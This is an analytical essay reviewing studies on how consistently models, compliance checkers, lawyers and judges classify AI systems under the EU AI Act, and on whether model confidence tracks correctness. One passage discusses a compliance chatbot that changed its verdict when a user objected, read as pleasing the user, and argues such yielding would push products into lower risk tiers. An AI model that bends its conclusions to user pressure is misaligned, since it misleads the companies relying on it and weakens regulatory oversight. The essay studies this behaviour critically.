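In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) built test cases for models that sort AI systems into tiers. They drew flowcharts of the Act's rules on prohibited and high-risk systems. They then wrote a prompt for each of four tiers and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write scenarios describing invented systems in that tier. Each scenario gives the company's role and the system's purpose, type, input data and field of use.

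The benchmark was demonstrated on one fairly small system. Software searched the Act for articles that resembled each scenario and passed them to Mistral Small 3.2, an open-weight model, which had to reply with a single word. In the table, precision is the share of the system's labels for a tier that were correct, and recall is the share of scenarios in that tier that it labeled correctly. F1 combines the two.

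| Tier | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The system did well on the upper two tiers but found only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios. It labeled most of the others "limited". It used that label about 145 times and was wrong about 71 times. Since it misplaced only about 18 scenarios from the upper two tiers, more than 50 of the wrong "limited" labels must have gone to minimal-risk systems. A company that trusted such a label would take on transparency duties that didn't apply to it, which usually costs less than missing a high-risk classification.

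Overall, the system labelled 71% of the scenarios correctly, but it would probably do worse on a realistic mix of products, because most AI systems belong in the lower two tiers. For a company with 10 high-risk, 20 limited-risk and 70 minimal-risk products, it would label about 47 of the 100 correctly if its recall in each tier stayed the same.

The high scores for prohibited and high-risk systems should be read with caution because the model that wrote the scenarios was given the label in advance. For the prohibited tier, the prompt included the text of Article 5 and asked for systems that clearly violated it. One result was a "subconscious influence engine" that uses hidden audio to nudge shoppers "without their conscious awareness". A company is unlikely to describe its product that way. The description also echoes the wording of the prohibition, which makes it easy for the search software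 to find the right article, whereas the CV tool's description contains no such clue.

In some of the harder scenarios, the label is doubtful. One scenario in the benchmark describes a system that manipulates social media content to influence how people vote, and it is labelled "high-risk". Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that the system could equally be prohibited. A model that answered "prohibited" would be marked wrong, even though that may be the better legal answer.

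The benchmark also defines limited risk differently from the Act. Davvetas and colleagues base their definition partly on Article 10, which sets data-governance duties for high-risk systems. They describe limited-risk systems as those that operate in or near critical fields without posing significant harm, whereas the Act's transparency tier, under Article 50, covers things like chatbots and generated content. Their reported prompt named the four tiers without defining them, so the low scores for the bottom two tiers may partly reflect unclear labels.

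Davvetas and colleagues checked some of the scenarios themselves and say that legal experts still need to validate the set. They report one set of scores and no repeated runs, so the results don't measure whether the model gives the same answer each time. The model they tested was fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so the results also don't show what stronger models can do. The scenarios are public, so anyone could test a newer model's consistency by running it twenty times on each one. The results would be most useful for the doubtful scenarios, if lawyers labelled them first.

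### Twelve compliance checkers

Many companies will get their first answer about their risk tier from a free online checker. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), Tao, Kahraman and colleagues searched for compliance checkers on Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store of custom chatbots. They found 45 candidates, inspected them in September 2025 and kept the 12 that were public, carried out an actual assessment, had enough users and relied on the final text of the Act.

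Eight of the 12 compliance tools are questionnaires, including one run by the European Commission. Two are chatbots, and two are technical tools that examine documents or test results but do not assign tiers. The most popular questionnaire, from a non-profit, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

The researchers wrote six scenarios, mostly textbook cases, and entered each into the eight questionnaires, which gave them 48 reports. They examined what the reports contained and how definite they were. They did not try to establish the correct legal answer for every report, so the study has no accuracy rate.

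Tao and colleagues measured how definite the reports were by counting sentences with at least one hedging word or phrase, such as "may" or "likely", from a list of 213. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained one. In the scientific texts that researchers first used to study such words, the share was between 13% and 23%. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that there are good reasons for legal advice to be more conditional than a biology paper, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, and the differences between scenarios are more informative.

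| Scenario | Expected result | Average share of sentences with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| CV screening | High-risk | 49% |
| General-purpose AI model | Separate rules for such models | 59% |
| Emotion recognition at work | Prohibited | 67% |
| Online shop's chatbot | Transparency duties | 68% |
| Spam filter | Minimal risk | 73% |
| Model used only for research | Outside the Act | 73% |

A spam filter is a standard example of a minimal-risk system, yet the reports on it contained more hedging than those on CV screening. Every sentence of the spam-filter report from the Commission's checker contained a hedge. With only eight reports per scenario, small differences between the averages mean little, but a user could not tell from the amount of hedging whether a case was legally doubtful.

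A checker's answer can be hedged because the law is unclear, a fact is missing, or the checker's owner fears liability, and the reports often didn't distinguish these reasons. Tao and colleagues suggest that a report should state its current conclusion, the missing fact, and how the answer would change once the user supplied it. For the CV tool, the report might classify the tool as exempt unless recruiters can use the flag to hide applicants.

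Many reports also omitted information a reader would need to check the label. Only four of the eight questionnaires reported the user's role, such as provider of the system or business using it. Only two established whether the product was an AI system or a general-purpose model, which come under different rules.

### Questionnaires and chatbots

The eight questionnaires in the study follow fixed rules, so the same answers always produce the same result until the owner edits the rules. They don't use the sampling and rounding that make language models' outputs vary. A questionnaire can still misclassify a system, and everyone who gives the same answers will then get the same wrong result.

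The TÜV Risk Navigator had a question about "real-time biometric identification" and labelled any system that did this as prohibited. The Act prohibits it only when law enforcement uses it remotely in public places. A private stadium that used live face recognition to spot banned fans would therefore be labelled prohibited, although remote identification outside law enforcement is high-risk under the European Commission's draft. The stadium's owner could avoid the wrong label only by falsely denying that the system identifies people. A checker from TRAIL ML included the law-enforcement condition in its question. Each checker would return the same result for the stadium every time, but the two checkers' results would differ.

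Questionnaires also leave the difficult legal judgments to the user. The same answers always produce the same classification, but the answers can depend on who fills in the form. A form might ask whether a system profiles people, which is most of the dispute about the CV tool. An employee who ticks "yes" will get "high-risk", while a colleague who ticks "no" for the same product may get an exemption. If a form has three such questions, and two employees agree on each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, they will agree on all three only 51% of the time (0.8³).

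Tao and colleagues saw none of the 12 compliance tools check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before drawing a legal conclusion. One questionnaire had a yes-or-no question with a double negative, which could easily confuse users, much as the models in the insurance experiment made errors on negated questions.

In principle, a chatbot can do better here. It can let users describe their product in their own words, explain what profiling means and ask whether recruiters can sort by the flag. But the model then makes the legal judgment, so the result is subject to the same inconsistency as other model classifications.

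The study's evidence about chatbots is thin, because one of the two follows a mostly fixed script. The other is a custom version of ChatGPT, which is OpenAI's model with added instructions. The researchers gave it the same prompt with two base models. It classified the system as prohibited with GPT-4o and as high-risk with GPT-5, the answer the researchers considered correct. GPT-5 may well be better at this, but they report only one answer from each model, so the difference could also be due to chance.

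In another conversation, a chatbot wrongly called a system prohibited and switched to "high-risk" when the user objected. Tao and colleagues see this as a sign that the chatbot was trying to please the user. But the change was an improvement, and a good adviser should change an answer when someone points out a mistake. A fair test would also object to correct answers, sometimes with a new fact and sometimes without one. A reliable chatbot would change those answers only when the new fact affected the classification.

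A company has a strong reason to object to "high-risk" and almost none to object to "minimal risk", so a chatbot that gives way to objections would tend to place products in tiers that are too low. Suppose a chatbot correctly labels 80 of 100 high-risk products, users object to every "high-risk" answer, and the chatbot changes its answer half the time. Only 40 products will keep the right label, and nobody will challenge the 20 that it mislabeled at first. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for manipulating a risk assessment to reach a lower tier. A chatbot that gives way easily would make a lower tier easy to reach, even for a company that honestly believed its objections.

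People can manipulate a questionnaire too, by going back and changing an answer. But if the answers are saved, a reviewer can see which one decided the result and ask why the company ticked "no" for profiling. A chatbot's result may depend on one remark in a long conversation, and replaying the conversation may not produce the same result.

A company could combine the two by having a model answer each legal question separately, with quotations from the product's documents, and then using fixed rules to determine the tier from the answers. Davvetas and colleagues had flowcharts that could be the basis for such rules, but they used them to create the test scenarios and asked the tested system for the tier directly. With separate answers, repeated runs would show which question the model answered inconsistently. For the CV tool, twenty runs might agree on everything except whether the flag evaluates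 the applicant, and a lawyer could then focus on that question. If the company ran the model only once, however, the rules would produce a definite tier even if another run might have given a different answer.

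## How far human classifiers agree, and how models compare

A company that distrusts a model's answer about the CV tool can ask a lawyer, but a second lawyer might disagree with the first. A fair standard of consistency for models therefore depends on how often careful people disagree when they classify the same systems under the AI Act. The few experiments that measure this are small.

### Lawyers sorting systems into tiers

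In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people who work on AI, seven with a legal background, to sort eight systems into the four tiers of a draft of the Act. Four systems were obvious cases that the draft mentioned, such as a spam filter. The other four came from publications that describe them as difficult. One of these measured a truck driver's fatigue and played a sound to push the driver to keep going.

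Each participant first classified four of the systems after reading the relevant articles. They then classified the other four with a decision tree, a chart of 20 questions that leads to a tier. The researchers rotated the systems so that each system got eight classifications without the tree and eight with it. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Group | Obvious, no tree | Obvious, with tree | Non-obvious, no tree | Non-obvious, with tree |
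|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| No legal background | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Every alpha here is below the 0.67 that Krippendorff recommends as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. On the non-obvious systems, the lawyers without the tree disagreed 80% as much as they would have if their labels had been randomly shuffled.

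Only two to five lawyers classified each system without the tree, so a difference such as 0.20 versus 0.12 could easily be due to chance. The gap between obvious and non-obvious systems is more credible because it appears in both the group with the tree and the group without it.

Lawyers made mistakes even on the obvious systems. With the tree, their accuracy on these rose from 71.4% to 78.6%, or from 10 to 11 correct answers out of 14. Nearly half of the participants who used the tree put one of these systems, which recognised patients' emotions, in the limited-risk tier. The rest chose the reference label, high-risk.

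Much of the disagreement was about vague words. Some lawyers counted offenders as a vulnerable group and concluded that the draft prohibited software that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. Others treated the software as an ordinary high-risk tool for law enforcement. The tree may have made this worse, because its first question was whether the system could cause "significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values". One lawyer asked when harm becomes significant. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to call every system prohibited.

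The descriptions were also only a line long, and some participants said they had to guess at a system's purpose. Lawyers might well agree more today if they had fuller descriptions, the final text of the Act and the Commission's draft examples.

A more recent test used real documentation but covered only two systems. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts, none of them lawyers, which risk tier each system belonged in. All five called a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs high-risk. The second tool marks out structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell, so only three of the ten possible pairs of experts agreed. The experts had already seen that an AI tool classified both systems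 as high-risk, which may have increased their agreement.

The CV tool with the gap flag resembles the medical tool more than the CV ranker, because its tier also depends on a disputed reading of what the software does.

Experts with similar training may also agree because they share a blind spot. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), raters sorted the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three classes and reached a kappa of 0.69 (Fleiss' version, for more than two raters). They agreed most on duties to produce documents and least on requirements that called for judgment about AI-specific risks. The paper notes that agreement among people with the same professional profile measures their consistency and does not show that their reading of the law is valid.

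### Employees with a questionnaire

In many companies, an engineer or product manager classifies a product before any lawyer sees it. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied how well such employees do this. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, turned the final Act into an online decision tree and tested it with 78 employees of a large industrial company. Eleven used it on their own AI projects while the researchers watched, and 67 used it alone.

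The participants the researchers observed had trouble with several of the AI Act's terms, including "AI system". "Safety component" was harder still, because the Act and some EU product laws define it differently. An engineer who knows machinery law's definition could apply it here and get the wrong tier without noticing. Participants were also unsure about "direct interaction with natural persons" and "synthetically generated content". When the questionnaire asked about prohibited practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use.

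Of the 67 participants who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether any of 20 EU product laws covers the system and requires an outside check. Answering it properly takes detailed knowledge of each law. Participants opened the definitions and worked examples most often. Only six clicked for an expert's contact details, although participants gave having an expert available the highest rating in the survey afterwards.

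Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that such help supports more consistent classification, but their experiment can't show this. The participants classified their own projects, so the study does not measure whether two people would put the same system in the same tier. Giving all 67 participants the same ten product descriptions would have measured this. The projects also had no reference labels, so it is unclear whether the 46 people who reported no difficulty were right or had misread a term without realising it, as some of those under observation did.

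### AIReg-Bench

The most detailed comparison of models with legally trained people covers compliance assessment, which comes after choosing a tier. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) used invented systems, all high-risk by design, and asked whether each system's technical documentation showed compliance with one article of the Act. The results therefore don't directly measure whether models or people can agree on a tier.

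GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 120 excerpts of documentation. They cover eight uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and five articles, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. For each combination of use and article, the model wrote one excerpt steered towards compliance and two steered towards a subtle violation. Six annotators (two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student) then scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with three annotators scoring each excerpt.

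The annotators' alpha was 0.651. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one who scored about 0.9 points low on average and another who scored 0.6 points high. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786, so the annotators disagreed partly about how strictly to score and less about which systems were worse. Marino and colleagues kept everyone's scores in the main analysis, because dropping people after seeing the results would have let them choose the answer.

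Ten models from 2024 and 2025 then scored the same excerpts. The table compares six of them with the annotators' median score.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score | Model higher | Model lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
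| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

This kappa weights each error by the square of its size, so a four-point miss counts sixteen times as much as a one-point miss. This is why o3 can score 0.723 even though it matches the median on fewer than 40% of excerpts.

Five of the ten models scored too high more often than too low, even though the instructions asked for rigorous and objective scores. o3 mini was the most lenient. A company that relied on it would often think its documentation was better than the annotators judged it to be, and would have less reason to fix it.

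Asking GPT-4o for "harsh" and "critical" scores brought its scores closer to the annotators' on average but moved them further away on individual excerpts. Its average excess over the median fell from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, and its average error rose from 0.56 points to 0.64. The shift is another example of prompt sensitivity.

Comparing the best model's 0.863 with the annotators' 0.651 is unfair to the annotators. The two figures use different formulas, and the annotators' figure measures how well individuals agree with one another, while the model's measures how well it agrees with their median, which smooths out individual quirks. Suppose three lawyers and a model each pick the right one of two labels 80% of the time, independently. Any two of the lawyers will agree on 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). The majority of the three will be right about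 90% of the time, so the model will agree with the majority on 74% of cases and seem more reliable than the lawyers, even though it is equally reliable.

The median also hides disagreement. For one credit-scoring system, the three annotators gave scores of 1, 5 and 5 on risk management. The median is 5, so a model that answered 5 would get full marks and a model that answered 1 would be four points off, even though it agreed with one annotator.

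Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer test of whether a model could replace one of the annotators. It compares the model's scores and that annotator's scores with those of the remaining annotators. On a set of 60 excerpts with three annotators, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. So at least one 2025 model could have replaced any one of these three annotators, and today's models can probably do at least as well. But the test covers only three annotators. It also doesn't show how often a model would score the same excerpt differently, because the researchers report no repeated runs.

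Kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.45 to 0.92. The highest was between GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini, which agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the annotators. Both scored 42.5% of the excerpts too high, so a company that used one to check the other would often get confirmation of a score that was too generous.

### Judges who decide similar cases differently

Professional judges also differ in strictness. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed US asylum decisions, including 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

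The two judges heard different applicants with different stories. But clerks assigned cases at random, so over many cases each judge should have received a similar mix. If so, at least 83% (88 − 5) of these applicants would have had a different result before the other judge. These two judges were extreme, but half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that differed from the court's average by more than 50%.

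The gap between two judges' grant rates shows only the minimum amount they disagree, since judges with equal rates can still reach opposite decisions on the same cases. Quotas could therefore equalise the rates without making judges agree about individual cases. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues proposed better training and stronger appeals rather than quotas.

Others doubted that reform could achieve much. In *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, the immigration law scholar Legomsky asked whether consistency is achievable without unacceptable drawbacks. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008) quotes Legomsky's answer that people must sometimes "learn to live with unequal justice because the alternatives are worse". Taylor, in *Refugee Roulette in an administrative law context*, compared asylum with disability benefits, where attempts at reform have an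 "unhappy history". Ten years after the original study, CGRS's *Recent TRAC Reports Reinforce the Conclusion that Asylum Decision-Making Remains Arbitrary* (2017) described new research that again found disparities in asylum decisions.

Some of the variation seems unrelated to judges' views of the law. Chen's *Can AI Improve Asylum Decision-Making?* lists findings that judges grant asylum less often when the weather is very hot or cold, and more often before lunch than after it. Scheduling may explain the lunch finding, because a court may hear different kinds of cases at different times of day. The weather finding is harder to explain this way, because courts don't schedule hearings around the weather.

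An organisation can measure such differences more directly with a "noise audit", in which several employees independently classify the same files. Hanif and colleagues' experiment was in effect a small noise audit of the AI Act's tiers. A company could run its own by giving the CV tool's documentation to five of its lawyers.

### Is it enough for a model to match people?

The practical reason to judge models by a human standard is that, without a model, the company would rely on a lawyer or on an employee with an online form to classify the CV tool. If replacing a lawyer with a model changes the answer no more often than replacing that lawyer with another, the company loses no consistency and probably saves money. Requiring perfect consistency would hold models to a standard that asylum courts, with trained judges and several levels of appeal, have not come close to meeting.

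However, a human standard is easiest to meet where people agree least. The lawyers' alpha of 0.20 on non-obvious systems is so low that a set of models answering almost at random could match it. Being as consistent as lawyers therefore means very little for borderline products, where companies most need help. The standard also depends on who sets it, and the studies above drew on law students, ethicists and academics as well as practising lawyers.

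Another reply is that one model's errors repeat across all its users. Suppose 100 companies sell similar gap-flagging tools and each consults its own lawyer. If each lawyer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about 20 companies will get the wrong tier, and the conflict with the other 80 may alert a regulator or a competitor. If all 100 ask the same highly stable model and it is wrong about this kind of tool, all of them will get the wrong tier and none will see a conflict. The model may have the same overall error rate as the lawyers, but its errors are concentrated on the same products and the people they affect.

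This reply is good but has limits. Lawyers' errors aren't independent either, because lawyers read the same guidelines and law-firm briefings. A shared error is also easier to correct, since a single new example from the Commission could fix all 100 classifications. And companies use different models and prompts, which would probably often produce different answers, given the kappas between models.

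Defenders of human judgment also point out that a person can be questioned. A client can ask a lawyer which fact decided the matter and whether changing the product would change the advice. A model will answer the same questions, but the split appeals showed that its explanation is a poor predictor of its answer on another run.

People give unreliable explanations too. No judge influenced by the weather would cite it as a reason for refusing asylum. Hanif and colleagues found that participants liked the decision tree partly because it let them justify decisions they had made intuitively. But a lawyer can remember last year's advice and has a professional duty to stand behind it.

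An article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog argues that AI should support, not replace, the people who decide refugee claims, partly because developers generally build language models to risk giving an invented answer rather than express uncertainty. People don't always express uncertainty either. The AIReg-Bench annotators often disagreed, but they rarely used the option to mark an excerpt as difficult to assess.

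Using human agreement as the standard for models also tends to mix up disagreement between classifiers with inconsistency within a single classifier. Two lawyers who disagree about the CV tool may each have a coherent view. One may treat every flag about an applicant as an evaluation, and will classify the next such product the same way. The company can plan around that view or argue against it. If one model classifies the tool as high-risk in fourteen runs and exempt in six, the company has no settled view to plan around.

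A model's stability should therefore be compared with that of a single lawyer who classifies the same file twice, far enough apart to have forgotten the first answer. None of the AI Act studies above measured this. Hanif and colleagues showed each system to each participant once, and AIReg-Bench compares different annotators. Two experts bring different training and opinions to a case, while two runs of one model use the same network and text. We would expect a model to agree with itself more than two experts agree with each other, but in the Italian tax judgments it agreed with itself less.

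## Whether a model's confidence tracks correctness

A model that classifies the CV tool can also give a confidence score, such as 90%. If these scores were reliable, a company could accept the high-confidence classifications and pay a lawyer to check the rest. The company would have to test the scores first, because in Yorke's experiment the same confidence threshold flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of labels for review, depending on the configuration.

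### Scoring a model's confidence

Suppose that a model classifies ten products, gives every answer 90% confidence and gets six right. The usual measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

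ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. All ten answers here fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30.

The Brier score takes the answers one at a time. If pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The model gave 90% confidence for each of ten answers and got six right. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Lower is better, so the model did worse than if it had given 50% confidence for every answer, which would have scored 0.25.

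A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. If a model gets six of ten answers right and gives all ten 60% confidence, its ECE is 0, but a reviewer can't use those scores to find the four mistakes. A second model that gives 90% to its six right answers and 50% to its four wrong ones has an ECE of 0.26, even though a reviewer who checked only the 50% answers would find every mistake. The Brier score, for which lower is better, ranks the second model higher, at 0.11 compared with 0.24 for the first.

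Some researchers also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for the first model, which is no better than chance, and 1 for the second. The AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it would still be 1 if the second model gave 99% to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones. It measures how well confidence identifies the answers to review, but not how many of the remaining answers are right.

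Any of these measures can be misleading on a small test. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 90% confidence to ten answers would, by chance, have an ECE of about 0.07 on average.

### Three sources of confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways, and for the CV tool the results could easily differ. A model might answer "exempt" in fourteen of twenty runs, state 95% confidence each time, and give the word "exempt" a probability above 99% when writing it.

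The 95% is stated confidence, which is easy to get from any model by asking for a probability along with the answer. But the model generates that number as text, and it need not match the computation behind the answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models without built-in reasoning rounded to a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers about life expectancy, much as people do. Reasoning models did so in 61%.

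Training can also inflate stated confidence. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models start out fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but become less so when companies train them to follow instructions and please human raters. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. If a company pasted the CV tool's classification into a new chat and asked how likely it was to be right, it might therefore get a lower number than in the original chat.

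The 99% is a token probability, which software reads from the scores behind the verdict. Some providers don't reveal these scores, and OpenAI showed only the top five for GPT-4o. A bigger problem is that the model usually settles on a verdict while reasoning, before it writes the verdict down. Michael and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that token probabilities were 3% to 20% higher in the answer than in the reasoning before it.

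Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested a Qwen3 model with its reasoning switched off and on. Answers with higher token probabilities were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with it on. With reasoning on, a reviewer who checked the least probable answers first would therefore have started with the better ones.

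The remaining figure, 70%, is the share of runs that agree. Measuring it takes twenty runs instead of one, but it captures variation in the reasoning that can't be seen from the final token. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%. In the contract experiment described earlier, one in five of the labels that Jev gave all twelve times were wrong.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model's consistent answers are wrong, using 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. They asked each question 50 times. On hard science questions with four options, the full-size model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but its answers agreed less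 often, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. The course did not record the exact model versions, but a smaller rerun with recorded versions found the same pattern.

Higher agreement went with more correct answers in every comparison, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6. Using a second company's model helps only partly, because GPT and two smaller Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

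Reasoning seems to make errors more repetitive. Althoubi asked each question eight times and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. On the same kind of science questions, turning on reasoning raised this rate from 65% to 77% for the smaller of two Qwen3 models, and the rate rose in all ten comparisons across five tests. But reasoning also reduced the average share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14%. Repeated runs are therefore less likely to expose the errors that a reasoning model still makes.

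Some models are overconfident by all three measures. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models to pick the correct one of two responses. GPT-4o was right about half the time. Its ECE was 0.39 with stated confidence, 0.45 with token probabilities and 0.47 with the share of ten runs that agreed. Asking the model to state its confidence used the fewest resources and gave the smallest error, but 0.39 is still far too large to rely on.

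### Hard questions and newer models

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publishing their analysis plan. The models' average stated confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. The gap varied widely between models, as the results on 86 logic puzzles from the US law school admission test show. The puzzles test reasoning and require no legal knowledge.

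| Model | Right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 100% |
| o3 | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% |

GPT-4o was 50 points too confident, while o3 was 15 points too cautious. Models tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. To check that difficulty was the cause, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was 10%. With a margin of twenty years, their average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%.

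Part of this pattern is statistical, because confidence that follows accuracy only loosely will be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high. The pattern is still a practical problem, because an average can hide it. Suppose a company's model correctly classifies 76 of 80 easy products and 12 of 20 borderline ones. If the model gives 88% confidence to every answer, its ECE over the 100 products is exactly 0, but it is 28 points too confident on the borderline products, which include the CV tool.

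Newer models differ at least as much. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been at the scene, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would give an average Brier score of 0.1875.

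| Model | Right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 77% | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with 25% confidence would, even though all of them answered more than half the questions correctly. The scores of successive Claude Opus versions improved from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103, and Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on every type of question. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, was by far the worst. The human score comes from one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, so it is only a rough comparison.

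It is therefore no longer safe to assume that every model is overconfident, or that every model is well calibrated. Newer versions of these models have since been released, and buyers can't easily look up how well calibrated those are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

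### When none of the options is right

The most direct legal test uses multiple-choice questions, some of which leave out the true answer. US judges often cite an earlier case and add a short summary of its holding, the legal point it decided. CaseHOLD is a set of such passages from real opinions with the summary blanked out, and a model has to choose the missing summary from five holdings. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) added a sixth option, that none of the five was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the true holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

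In a pilot with 1,000 passages, GPT-6 Luna gave an answer and its confidence in that answer. When no holding was right, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models, the same type as Jev. In the main study, GPT-6 Luna was right on 62% of the passages. A model with that accuracy and 91% confidence in every answer would also have an ECE of 0.29.

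GPT-6 Luna's confidence was much too high, but it partly separated better answers from worse ones. Treating every answer below 90% confidence as "none" cut wrong picks to about the level Demir achieved by letting a decision model veto answers. Finding the right cut-off requires a set of questions with known answers, which a company classifying products under the AI Act may not have.

The main study compared four decision models with six ordinary generative models. Demir did not ask the generative models for their confidence this time, so the results show only how often each model picked a holding or chose "none". The table includes eight of the ten models.

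| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
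| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also rejected the right holding in about a quarter of the passages that had one. Much of its lead therefore comes from answering "none" more often. Users of a decision model can adjust how often it abstains by choosing how high the probability of "none" must be before they act on it. When Demir set pplx-decider to reject right holdings as rarely as Gemini did, it spotted 57.7% of the passages with no right answer, compared with 62.2% for Gemini. Gemini was better at abstaining correctly, but it cost about 55 times as much.

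Gemini alone chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of passages. Accepting its answer only when pplx-decider agreed reduced this to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. About half of the wrong answers remained because both models chose the same wrong holding.

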